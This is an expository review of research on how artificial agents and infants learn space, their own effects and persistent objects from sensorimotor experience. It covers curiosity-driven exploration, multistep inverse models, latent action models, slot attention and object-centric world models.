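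The comparison is good evidence that the structure came from the agent's experience, because the same network failed to find it on the grid when the experience was inconsistent. However, the simulated world made the task easier, since the camera kept the same orientation however the arm moved and the room shifted as a single block. Training also needed a lot of data, at 150,000 transitions for 25 reachable squares, although Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did not try to optimise the network. They also did not test how well it generalised.

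### Learning the layout of unknown sensors

An agent can learn about its body from much less data if it assumes more about its sensors. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) simulated a robot that drove around a room on two treads. It had 29 sensors, and the learning program had no information about what any of them measured. Twenty-four were distance sensors arranged in a ring, one of them broken. The others were a battery gauge and the four parts of a compass.

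The robot drove at random for five minutes, which gave 3,000 sets of readings. The program treated two sensors as similar if their values tended to be close at each moment and if, over the whole period, they spent about the same share of time at each value. It then grouped sensors that were connected by a chain of similar pairs. All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group, and each of the other sensors was in a group of its own. The program then placed the 23 sensors on a map so that those with similar readings were close together. Two dimensions were enough, and the map showed a ring with a gap at the broken sensor.

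With this map, the program could measure how patterns flowed around the ring as the robot moved. It tried 32 combinations of tread speeds and averaged the flow that each produced. It then used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that accounted for most of the variation among these averages. This gave the agent one control for turning and one for advancing, in place of separate controls for the two treads. The program also recovered the layout of a 5×5 grid of light sensors that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast.

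The speed of this learning depends on the assumption that neighbouring sensors behave alike. Pierce and Kuipers also assume that sensor readings change in proportion to motor commands almost everywhere. In their simulated world, only the robot moves, it stops immediately when its motors do, and its sensors have no noise. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (2001) that this work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem.

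### What the naive agents assume

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that these agents must rely on some assumptions about the world. One is that small movements usually cause small changes in sensation. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz call this a strong assumption. It fails at the edge of a door, where a tiny movement can bring a new room into view.

Another assumption, as with the moving wall in *Grounding Perception*, is that the surroundings change less often than the agent moves. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the one fundamental requirement on how its agent explores. The assumption is reasonable in an empty room but less so in a busy street.

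The sensors and the scene must be rich enough for the agent to tell different situations apart. In a featureless white room, every movement matches every other, and no φ function emerges. Terekhov and O'Regan cite an experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical stripes were later blind to the movement of horizontal objects.

Finally, the agent can recognise a change as spatial only if it can cancel that change. If objects in *Discovering space* could also move in depth, the simulated arm, which moves only in a plane, would treat this as a change in the object itself, like a change of colour. An agent can also mistake a non-spatial change for a spatial one. Suppose an agent can turn its head and adjust its pupil, and senses the direction and brightness of a lamp. Its actions change its sensations in two ways, and a lamp that only moves around it changes them in one. By the calculation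 used for the rat, 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the agent finds a space of one dimension. If the lamp can also dim, the calculation becomes 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and brightness counts as a second dimension of space. Laflaquière and colleagues accept this, and argue that such a representation would still be useful to an agent that can cancel changes in brightness.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary scenes contain many objects. When one of them moves and the agent follows it, everything else in view moves the other way, so the agent can't cancel the whole change. *Discovering space* avoids this by using a single object, and suggests that an agent facing many objects could look for changes it can compensate for in small parts of its sensory input. The paper's program also finds the compensating movements from the arm's known geometry and the object's actual displacement, information a naive agent wouldn't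 have.

All four assumptions are weaker than assuming three-dimensional space, since they also hold in the world of sound. But they are still priors, and they leave the agent a lot to learn. Laflaquière and colleagues think natural selection has probably given people priors about space to speed up their development, even if an agent could in principle do without them.

### Does finding symmetries require acting?

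The grid agent's most valuable assumption was a symmetry, and machine-learning researchers have studied how an agent might discover symmetries. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) consider a grid world like the earlier one, but the object can also change colour. Its symmetries divide into three groups: horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and colour changes. They call a representation disentangled, with respect to such a division, if it has a separate part for each group and each group affects only its own part. Moving the object, for example, would not change the part that represents colour. Rotations in three dimensions cannot be divided by axis in this way, because the result depends on the order in which they are applied.

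The same symmetries can sometimes be divided in unhelpful ways that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues believe an agent could find the natural division by acting and noticing what stays the same, but they leave the method to future work.

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that still pictures alone are not enough to learn how actions change the world. Suppose an action changes an object's colour from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds produce the same pictures, so a learner given only these pictures, in no order, cannot tell which world it is in. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on still pictures learned the position of a dot on a wrap-around plane, but not how actions changed that position. A second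 network learned this from transitions (a picture, an action and the next picture).

The paper's title overstates what the theorem proves. The learner needs transitions, and acting is one way to get them. A learner could get the same transitions from a recording of someone else's actions. Even a film of the object would reveal the order of the colours, though not which action caused the change. The advantage of acting is that the agent can choose which transitions to collect.

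Later work relaxed some of the requirements. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, trained a network that learns the group structure of actions from transitions without being given the group in advance. Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, extended the theory from agents with a fixed base to agents that move around freely. They prove that the way actions combine matches the way their predicted sensory effects combine. For example, if an agent predicts that a step left followed by a step right will change nothing, it can infer that the two steps cancel. The proof ignores momentum and assumes that every action is reversible. That assumption fails if an agent jumps down from a ledge and has no way back up.

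### How far the approach has scaled

Recent systems have learned how motor signals change sensations on real robots, but they started with much more knowledge than the rat had. Nobody seems to have built a physical robot that discovers three-dimensional space from scrambled signals in an ordinary room. The original simulations were also small. *Discovering space* used one arm and one object, and *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) used one arm with a retina, where the agent learned that the retina could shift in a plane and rotate.

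Some newer theory requires even less of the sensors. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) considers a three-jointed arm that turns in steps of one degree and whose only feedback is an occasional click. If the arm's controller learns to predict the clicks as well as possible, it must have built an internal copy of the arm's space of possible postures. But that space may have up to 47 million postures, and visiting them all would take an agent a very long time.

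Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, bring the approach closer to current machine learning. They train a forward model and an inverse model together, so the network has to keep the information that reveals which action took place. In a world with one movable dot, the network could describe each picture with 64 numbers but used only two dimensions, which formed a faithful map of the dot's position. It used four dimensions for two independently controlled dots and two for two dots that moved together.

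These numbers are counts of what the agent can control, which is not the same as space. For the rat's head, a method of this kind should find the 14 dimensions of bodily change, including the light entering each eye. To get from 14 to 6, an agent must also compare its own effects with changes in the world. Ivashkov and colleagues also use a convolutional network, which has the layout of the image built in, so shuffling the pixels would remove its advantage. Their method plans about as well as other recent ones, but the control tasks were simple.

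The most impressive results on physical machines come from *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its system learns a Jacobian, a table of how much each small motor change moves each point of the robot. This is close to what the rat's algorithm estimated in its first stage. During training, the robot executes random commands for two to three hours while 12 cameras that also measure depth record it. Afterwards, the system needs only one ordinary camera to control the robot. It learned to control four very different machines, including a soft pneumatic hand and a cheap arm with loose joints. On a rigid robot hand with 16 joints, the error was under three degrees per joint. The system could also control a soft platform without retraining after the researchers attached a 350-gram weight to it.

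Li and colleagues make no assumptions about the robot's materials or joints, but their system represents the scene in three dimensions from the start. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) drops the three-dimensional representation. Its network directly predicts how each motor change will move each pixel of the image, which allows the researchers to scale it up as a single large transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They train it on pixel motion measured by existing tracking software, so the network still doesn't have to discover on its own that images consist of things that move.

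## How does an agent tell its own effects from everything else?

The algorithm for the simulated rat's head kept the lights still while it measured the effects of movement, and kept the head still while the lights moved. A real agent's surroundings rarely stay still while it acts. Clouds drift and people walk past, so some of the changes it senses are exogenous, meaning they would have happened whatever it did. A lamp that comes on just after the agent presses a button may have nothing to do with the button.

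### Why random actions help

Suppose a timer lights a lamp at 80 out of 100 moments in the evening but only 20 out of 100 during the day. An agent has a button that does nothing. The agent is more active in the evening, so it presses the button at 80 of the 100 evening moments and 20 of the 100 daytime ones. On average, the lamp will be lit during 64 of the evening presses and 4 of the daytime presses, or 68 of the 100 presses in total. It will be lit during only 32 of the 100 moments without a press.

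| How the agent decides when to press | Lamp lit, out of 100 presses | Lamp lit, out of 100 moments without a press |
|---|---|---|
| By habit, mostly in the evening | 68 | 32 |
| By tossing a coin | 50 | 50 |

If the agent presses the button by habit, it would conclude that pressing more than doubles the chance of light, and a million more moments of data would only make it more certain. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to press, presses are equally common in the day and the evening, and the difference disappears except for random variation. With 100 moments with a press and 100 without, that variation typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points. A hundred times as much data reduces the gap to about 0.7 points.

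The agent could also avoid the mistake by comparing evenings when it presses with evenings when it doesn't, since the lamp is lit 80 per cent of the time in both cases. But it would have to know that the time of day matters. Deciding by coin toss whether to press makes pressing independent of all outside causes, including those the agent has never sensed.

However, random actions don't tell the agent which signals to check, or when. Suppose it has 10 actions and 1,000 sensory signals, and an effect may arrive up to 100 time steps after the action. That makes a million possible links. If the agent tests each one with a method that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false links, it will accept about 10,000 effects that don't exist.

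Three priors shorten the search: effects follow soon, occur near the body and are few. If the agent considers only the next three moments and the 20 signals that come from near its body, 600 links remain, and it can expect to accept only about 6 false ones. Assuming that effects are few narrows the search even more. If any combination of the million links is allowed, ln|H|, the measure from the grid example, is about 693,000. Assuming that each action has exactly one effect reduces this to 115, and adding the other two priors reduces it to 41. All three priors can be wrong. An oven takes minutes to heat up, a remote control works across a room, and a fuse switch turns off half the house.

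### Prediction error and the noisy television

Machine-learning researchers first ran into this problem when they tried to make agents curious. A simple way is to train a forward model and reward the agent for going wherever the model's predictions are wrong. As the model improves, familiar places stop yielding reward and the agent moves on.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on things that never become predictable. Suppose a pixel of television static is black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. If a door always opens when the agent pushes it, the error soon falls to zero. The agent therefore stops pushing the door, which it can control, and keeps watching the static. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves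 moving in a breeze, which would hold such an agent's attention forever although they make no difference to it.

An old proposal is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error, because an agent can't get better at predicting static. In 2017 Pathak and his co-authors knew of no practical way to measure this improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes one based on improvement in cumulative error, and points out that measuring the improvement from a single sample can still reward noise. Even a perfect measure would only identify what the agent can learn to predict, which includes things it doesn't control, such as a lamp on a timer.

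### Inverse models as a filter

Pathak and colleagues instead filtered the observations through an inverse model. Their network turns each of two successive observations into a list of features, then predicts from the two lists which action the agent took. Training on this task does little to make the network represent the leaves. A forward model then predicts the features of the next observation, and its prediction error is the curiosity reward.

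They tested this in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, where the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. It started 270 steps away, and its only reward besides curiosity came when it reached the vest. An agent whose curiosity came from predicting pixels could learn the task, but it struggled once the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the picture with white noise. The agent with the inverse model still scored perfectly.

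The filter works less well when the agent can cause the noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal with enough training. Training an inverse model favors features that include the television, because a new picture reveals that the agent switched channels. But the agent can't predict which picture will come next, so the prediction error never goes away.

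Pathak and his co-authors wanted features that covered both what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But their training objective rewards only features that capture what the agent controls, so the network may discard the car, or a ball rolling towards a robot.

The sensorimotor world models of Ivashkov and colleagues filter out what the agent can't control. When they added a second dot that moved at random, their network ignored it. In another test, the agent could shift a triangle but not turn it. Pictures reconstructed from the network's features then showed a blurred blob, because the features didn't record which way the triangle pointed. When the agent could also turn the triangle, the reconstruction was sharp.

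The inverse model in this system also prevents a failure that forward models are prone to when they learn their own features. A network can make its predictions perfect by giving every image the same features, which then contain no information about the image. The inverse model rules this out because it has to recover the action from those features.

Ivashkov and colleagues point out that their network encodes one image at a time, so it misses speed. If the recorded behaviour is biased, the network may also keep information that only coincides with the action. The agent that pressed its button mostly in the evening made the same mistake.

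### Looking several steps ahead

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, by Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), gave the problem a precise form. An agent walks along a path beside a pond and sees through a camera. Its position is the endogenous state s, which its actions can change. The ducks, the ripples and the light make up the exogenous state ξ. The probability of the next state then splits into two factors:

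P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and neither part of the state affects the other. This is stricter than saying the agent doesn't cause the ducks to move. If a duck could block the path, it would affect where the agent can go, so it would have to count as part of s.

Even when the world splits this neatly, an inverse model that looks only one step ahead can fail to identify where the agent is. Suppose six rooms form a ring, and the agent can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay put. A network might give rooms 1 and 4 the same code, A, rooms 2 and 5 the code B, and rooms 3 and 6 the code C. A followed by B then always means a clockwise move, A followed by C an anticlockwise one, and A followed by A no move. The network recovers every action correctly but can't distinguish opposite rooms. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous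 Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar ring, without the option of staying put.

The problem appears when we look three steps ahead. If the agent starts in room 1 and ends in room 4, its first action must have been a move. If it ends back in room 1, it may have stayed put first, as it does in three of the seven possible sequences. A network that has to predict the first action as accurately as possible must therefore give rooms 1 and 4 different codes.

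Efroni and his co-authors' algorithm runs many sequences of actions from the same starting point. It trains a classifier to guess from the final picture which sequence the agent followed. When the classifier cannot tell two sequences apart, they probably end in the same place, so the algorithm drops one of them. Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

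(S·A)² · H · log(|F|/δ)

Here S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in each attempt, |F| the number of classifiers under consideration and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The number of exogenous states does not appear. On the wrap-around grid with 100 positions and four actions, (S·A)² is 160,000, and adding a second dot that moves on its own would not change this. If the algorithm had to treat all 10,000 arrangements of the two dots as separate states, the figure would be 1.6 billion. The ducks may still affect the result through |F|, since a busier scene may need a larger set of classifiers, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of |F|.

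This algorithm requires the agent to return to its starting point after every attempt, which most robots can't do. Lamb and his co-authors removed the requirement. Their network takes an observation from now and one from k steps later, and predicts the first action in between. It is trained to predict that action as accurately as possible while using as few codes as possible to represent the observations. They prove that, with unlimited data, the codes correspond exactly to the endogenous states. The proof requires that the agent's choices don't depend on anything exogenous, and choosing at random guarantees this for the same reason as in the lamp example.

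The test used a robot arm that moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds, with people walking about in the background. From 14,000 pictures collected over six hours, the method learned codes that identified the arm's position 99.83 per cent of the time. A one-step inverse model reached 86.75 per cent and confused the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. A network trained to predict the whole next picture reached only 21 per cent. This is strong evidence that the method can filter out background activity in a real scene, but it used more than 1,500 pictures for each position.

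Random actions are also a poor way to explore. In a maze where a third of all actions sent the agent back to the start, the chance of taking 20 random steps without a reset was (2/3)^20, or about 1 in 3,300. After 25,000 steps, an agent that acted at random had seen no more than a quarter of the maze. Lamb and colleagues had another agent take one random action, then follow a plan to a place it had rarely visited. The network had to predict only the random action. This kept the benefit of randomisation but avoided aimless wandering, so the agent reached all 68 states.

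*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, by Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), found a gap in the guarantee. Lamb and his co-authors had assumed that it was enough to look D steps ahead, where D is the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Suppose that an agent in a hall can choose between two one-way loops, one through room b and then room c, the other through room d. The agent has no other choices. D is 3, but no starting point leads to both c and d in the same number of steps when that number is three or less, so the network never has to tell those rooms apart. Looking four steps ahead fixes this example. Levine and colleagues prove that if any number of steps is enough, 2D² + D steps are, which is 21 here.

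Sometimes no number of steps is enough. If the agent on the ring cannot stay put, it alternates between odd and even rooms, and the three codes suffice at any distance. Levine and his co-authors add a forward model that predicts each next code from the current code and the action, and they prove that this restores the guarantee for a large class of worlds. On that ring, however, the improved method can still produce only three codes. The switch between odd and even rooms happens whatever the agent does, so it is exogenous by the formal definition.

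All the guarantees assume that the exogenous part of the world doesn't matter to the agent's task. If the robot arm's task were to report whether the television was on, it would have discarded the information it needed. The theory of Lamb and his co-authors also requires a finite number of states and rules out irreversible changes, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break things.

### Inferring actions from video

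An ordinary inverse model needs a record of the agent's actions, which most video lacks. A latent action model is designed to infer the actions from the video itself. Its inverse model compares two successive frames and summarises the difference in a short code, the latent action. Its forward model then has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that the code has to capture whatever changed, because only the inverse model receives the second frame. Researchers can then train an agent to predict latent actions from video, and use a small set of labelled recordings to translate them into motor commands.

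Control plays no part in this procedure, and the code stores whatever best explains the difference between frames. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified linear model. If the changes between frames are uncorrelated with the frames themselves, training this model amounts to principal component analysis, which Pierce and Kuipers used to find the main patterns of flow around their robot.

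Suppose a robot arm's movements produce a pattern of change with variance 1, and a train passing behind it produces one with variance 4. If a latent action model's code is a single number, it will describe the train, which accounts for 80 per cent of the change. If the background is television static instead, with a total variance of 100 spread evenly over 1,000 patterns, each pattern has a variance of only 0.1, so the code will still describe the arm. The main danger for a latent action model is therefore coherent background motion, rather than the pure static that can hold a curious agent's attention indefinitely.

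Zhang and colleagues also found that the code captures actions better when the behaviour in the video is more random. If a person always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can predict the result from the first frame alone, so there is less reason for the code to include the action. This is a drawback when learning from videos of people, who seldom act at random.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested how much of the second frame leaks into the code. They used real robot videos and edited copies that showed a different robot making the same movement. They gave the inverse model a first frame with the original robot and a second frame with the substitute. If the code contained only the action, the forward model would have drawn the original robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something like the substitute,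 which means it was partly copying the second frame's appearance from the code. The match to the correct frame fell by 7.3 decibels, a more than fivefold increase in squared error, while the match to the substitute's frame was only 1.9 decibels below normal.

Lee and colleagues show that the damage depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the network's visual features respond to those changes. Nobody can control the background in existing videos, so most remedies change the features or add information about the actions. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found that even simple imitation could beat the standard method when the background moved. Training with a small number of true action labels improved the results significantly. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) divides the scene into objects so that training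 can focus on the relevant ones. These remedies use knowledge from outside the video, either about what the actions were or about what kinds of things move together.

Progress on everyday video has been partial. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained a model on varied footage in which no single kind of body recurs. The model's latent actions mostly describe changes at particular places in the camera's view. Even so, with a controller trained to translate known actions into latent ones, the system planned about as well as models trained on labelled actions. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) combines human, robot and simulated video, and takes its latent actions from a separate network with a built-in prior about three-dimensional structure. It still lists camera motion and background variation as problems.

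### Kittens and infants

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals need to cause the changes they see. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a striped drum with a pivoted bar in the middle. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the bar, and the other rode in a small gondola at the other end. Whenever the first kitten walked or turned, the bar moved the second in the same way, so both saw much the same thing.

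When an experimenter later lowered the kittens towards a surface, those that had walked put out their paws. They also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a drop covered with glass. The kittens that had ridden in the gondola did neither reliably, but they recovered after a few days of moving freely in the light. Held and Hein concluded that an animal learns to guide itself by sight only if what it sees varies with its own movements.

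Other explanations are possible. The tests measured how the kittens used their vision to move, so the kittens carried in the gondola may have seen perfectly well. They may have learned, correctly, that their steps in the gondola had no effect on what they saw. They may also have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that couldn't walk about still developed depth perception if they had something interesting to watch. The gondola experiment shows that seeing the same things isn't always enough for kittens to learn to guide their movements by sight, but it doesn't show that they have to walk about to learn this.

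In the standard test for human infants, an experimenter ties a ribbon from a three-month-old's leg to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves when the infant kicks. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey et al., 2019) reviews dozens of these experiments. Infants typically kick two or three times as often within a few minutes. In some versions, only an unusual movement, such as bending or straightening the knee, sets off the mobile, and infants begin to explore that movement within minutes too.

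Infants also learn which limb causes the effect. Between two and four months, they narrow their movements to the limb with the ribbon, earlier for arms than for legs. Jacquey and colleagues suggest that infants may use the reliability of an effect to find their own bodies, since they have full control over a hand but only partial control over a toy.

Infants' early learning is short-lived and specific. Two-month-olds remember the link for about a day, three-month-olds for a week and 18-month-olds for three months. If an experimenter replaces more than one of the mobile's objects, two-month-olds tested a day later behave as though they had never seen it. Three-month-olds can cope with two replacements but no more. Training in several different places helps three-month-olds carry the link over to a new one. One would expect this of a learner that has to find out from experience which features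 of a situation matter.

Increased kicking is an ambiguous measure, though. Infants' kicking varies a lot by itself, and researchers have often counted an infant as having learned once it kicks 1.5 times as often as before. Some infants could reach that threshold by chance or because a moving mobile excites them, so good experiments include infants whose mobile moves independently of their kicks. Even if the ribbon does increase kicking, infants may not understand that they are moving the mobile. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated a baby that had no model of cause and effect and only repeated actions that were followed by interesting effects. It also moved the connected limb more.

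Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso (2023) tracked the movements of both infant and mobile over time, and argued that pauses matter as well as kicks. An infant who keeps still can see that the mobile stops too, which constant kicking could not reveal. These pauses correspond to the moments without a press in the lamp example.

The evidence that such experience speeds up later skills is mixed. In the best-known study, three-month-olds spent a short session each day for two weeks wearing mittens that stuck to toys, and afterwards explored objects more than untrained infants did. But when Lee and Newell gave infants repeated sessions in which moving one arm produced a sound, the infants made more exploratory movements without starting to reach any earlier. Williams and Corbetta, however, found that infants touched an object more often if it had moved in response to their reaching. In a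 2021 critical review of the mitten studies, van den Berg and Gredebäck questioned both the results and the usual explanation of them.

### A robot that learns which points it moves

A system by Li and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, applies many of the same ideas to robots. It learns from random commands how each motor moves each visible point. Its main assumption is that small effects add together. If a small turn of one motor moves a fingertip 2 millimetres right, and a small turn of another moves it 3 millimetres up, making both turns should move it 2 millimetres right and 3 up.

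This assumption greatly reduces the data needed. Without noise, 16 independent commands would be enough to work out the effects of all the motors in a 16-joint hand in any one posture. Testing every combination of two settings per motor would take 65,536 commands. The system still needed hours of video because a motor's effect changes with the robot's posture, and a network has to learn how it changes.

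The system also assumes that effects appear immediately and on the robot itself. This suits a robot learning about its own body but leaves out the delayed and distant effects that matter when it uses a tool or throws a ball. Random commands partly protect the system from other movement in the scene. If someone walked past during training, their motion would be unrelated to the commands, so it would tend to average out, as the timer's lamp did when the agent tossed a coin.

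## What does assuming persistent objects consist of, and what does it buy?

A robot that knows how each motor moves each visible point can control its own body without grouping the points into things. But if it is about to push a cup into a plate, it helps to assume that the cup is one thing and the plate another. Assuming persistent objects means assuming that a scene divides into cohesive things, that each thing keeps its identity and its path even while hidden, that two things can't be in the same place, and that things affect one another mainly on contact. Developmental psychologists have attributed similar expectations to infants.

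### What each part rules out

Cohesion means that the parts of a thing stay together. Nine black squares can be arranged on the 10×10 wrap-around grid in about 1.9 trillion ways. If the agent assumes they form a solid 3×3 block, only 100 arrangements remain, one for each position. The agent can then predict all nine squares by predicting the block's movement.

Assuming that objects persist lets an agent link what it sees at different times. If it sees five dots in each of ten successive pictures, there are 120 ways to match the dots in one picture with those in the next, so there are 120^9, or about 5 × 10^18, ways to link them through all ten. If each dot moves at most one square at a time and the dots stay well apart, only one of these is possible. The assumption also helps when a dot is out of sight. If a dot passes behind a screen five squares wide at one square per step, the picture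 stays the same for five steps. An agent that predicts from the current picture alone can't tell when the dot will come out, but one that remembers the dot and assumes it is still moving can predict this by counting the steps.

Exclusion, the assumption that two things can't share a place, rules out less. One 3×3 block on the grid rules out 25 of the 100 positions for a second block. Exclusion mainly helps the agent know where to expect exceptions. When a moving block reaches another, it can't carry on unless the other block moves, so it may have to stop or turn.

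The contact assumption saves the most in a world with several objects. Suppose the grid has a second dot, and the agent has to predict whether the dot it controls will stay put or move in one of four directions. The table uses the same bound and accuracy goal as for the single dot.

| What the agent assumes about the second dot | Combinations to learn | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| It may matter wherever it is | 39,600 | 1,274,735 |
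| It matters only when it is next to the first dot | 2,000 | 64,438 |
| The same, and the rules are the same everywhere on the grid | 20 | 704 |

Each additional dot the agent can tell apart from the others multiplies the number of combinations in the first row by nearly a hundred. The other two rows stay the same if all dots push alike and only one touches the agent's dot at a time.

All four parts of the assumption have exceptions. For example, a biscuit stops being one thing when someone breaks it, a shadow can be in the same place as a table, and a magnet pulls a nail from a distance.

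### Finding objects by acting

Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, tested whether a naive agent could discover objects by finding patterns that stay the same while it moves. Their simulated world was a grid of 20×20 squares, each with one of three random values. The objects were two irregular patches, five to seven squares across, whose internal patterns never changed. At each step, each patch had a 10 per cent chance of moving, and the rest of the world had a 5 per cent chance of changing completely. The patches were as random as the background, so no still image could reveal them.

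The agent saw the world through a 3×3 window, which it moved at random. The program sorted what the agent saw into 250 typical views and recorded how often each movement led from one view to another. If the window is on the corner of a patch, moving it three squares to the right usually leads to the same next view, wherever the patch is. On the background, the same movement leads to a different view each time the background changes. The program linked views that reliably led to one another and then looked for groups of tightly linked views.

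After 30 million steps, the agent had found three groups, one for each of the two patches and a loosely linked one for the background. It could predict the rest of a patch from a glimpse of one part. When the researchers left out the record of movements, the agent could no longer separate the patches.

Some of the objects the program found differ from what people would call objects. Two separate patches that always moved together counted as one object, because the program didn't take into account whether they were connected in space. Two identical patches also counted as one, because the agent had no memory of where it had seen each. A background that never changed counted as a third object. The method failed with five or more patches, which kept covering one another, and with patches smaller than the window. It still worked when the agent had an extra action that rotated the patches.

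The agent therefore found cohesive patterns, but it didn't track individual things or learn how they affect one another. Even this took 30 million steps in a very small world, which helps explain why most designers build learners that already divide the world into objects.

### How slot attention divides a picture

An object-centric model is a model whose internal state is divided into one part per object. Many such models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. It stores objects in slots, a fixed number of vectors that all have the same format. It works as follows:

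1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a list of features, each describing a small region and where it is.
2. The program fills each slot with random numbers drawn from the same distribution.
3. It scores how well each feature fits each slot, then divides each feature among the slots in shares that add up to one.
4. For each slot, it averages all the features, weighted by the slot's shares.
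5. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, combines this average with the slot's previous contents.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5, usually for three rounds in all.

The share of feature i that goes to slot j is

share(i, j) = e^(score(i, j)) / Σ_l e^(score(i, l))

where the sum runs over all the slots. If a feature scores 2 for slot A and 0 for slot B, and there are no other slots, A gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, and B gets 12 per cent. The slots therefore compete for features. A slot that fits a region slightly better than the others gets more of it, which makes the slot resemble that region more closely in the next round. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round but had begun to specialise by the second.

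Nobody has to label the objects. During training, a second network turns each slot into a picture and a mask showing where that picture applies, then uses the masks to combine the pictures into one image. Training reduces the difference between that image and the original.

On computer-generated scenes with up to six solid shapes, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. An ordinary network that produced the slots in a fixed order scored 60.4. Because all slots work the same way, the researchers could add more after training, and the network then worked well on scenes with up to ten objects.

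Slot attention includes only part of the object prior. Competition between slots pushes each region of the picture into one slot, but a slot doesn't have to hold a physical object. In one of five runs on pictures of Tetris-like shapes, the network divided the picture into stripes. The original method also handles only still pictures, so persistence and contact have to come from a model of how the slots change over time.

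### How the slots change when the agent acts

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a system called FIOC-WM, writes this model in a form that shows the assumptions clearly. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each object i some properties that change, d_i, such as position and speed, and some that stay constant, c_i, such as colour and mass. Leaving out noise, the next state is

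d_i(t+1) = f_self(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ_j f_inter(d_i, d_j, c_j)

The function f_self describes what object i would do alone under action a. The sum covers only the objects interacting with i at that moment, so it usually leaves out most objects. This restriction is close to the contact assumption, but the system has to learn which pairs interact and could learn that two distant objects do.

The model uses the same two functions, with the same weights, for every object. If it learns from a red cube that cubes fall when pushed off a table, it can apply this to a blue cube in another slot. This leaves less to learn, as on the grid, where an action had the same effect everywhere.

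The model also has to learn which object an action moves directly. A motor command moves a robot's arm, and it moves a cube only if the arm is touching the cube. In the formula, the action is an input to f_self for every object, so the network has to learn that the command directly affects the arm but not the cube. f_inter accounts for the arm's effect on the cube.

Other models handle the action differently. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) represents it as a separate vector alongside the slots, and a transformer learns how they affect one another. COMET, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), combines the action with each slot separately, so the same command can affect an arm and a cube differently. Predicting all the next slots from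 a single action vector worked poorly because information about every object had to pass through that vector.

### Do agents with objects learn faster?

A direct way to test how much assuming objects helps is to add them to an existing agent and change little else. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, did this with STORM, an agent that learns a world model from pixels and then practises inside it. STORM is trained to reconstruct images accurately, and most of an image is background. In the action game Hollow Knight, its reconstructions showed the scenery well but missed the player's character and the boss.

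In the new version (OC-STORM), a person outlines the important objects in six frames of each Atari game, or 12 for each Hollow Knight boss. An existing segmentation network then tracks these objects and produces a vector for each one. The world model receives these vectors and a small version of the whole picture.

The Atari test allowed 100,000 steps of experience in each of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100, OC-STORM had a mean score of 134.8, compared with 114.2 for STORM. Their medians were close, at 43.8 and 42.5. More than half of the difference in means comes from one game, Krull, where OC-STORM scored about 760 and STORM about 461. Still, OC-STORM did better than STORM on 18 games, worse on seven and the same on one.

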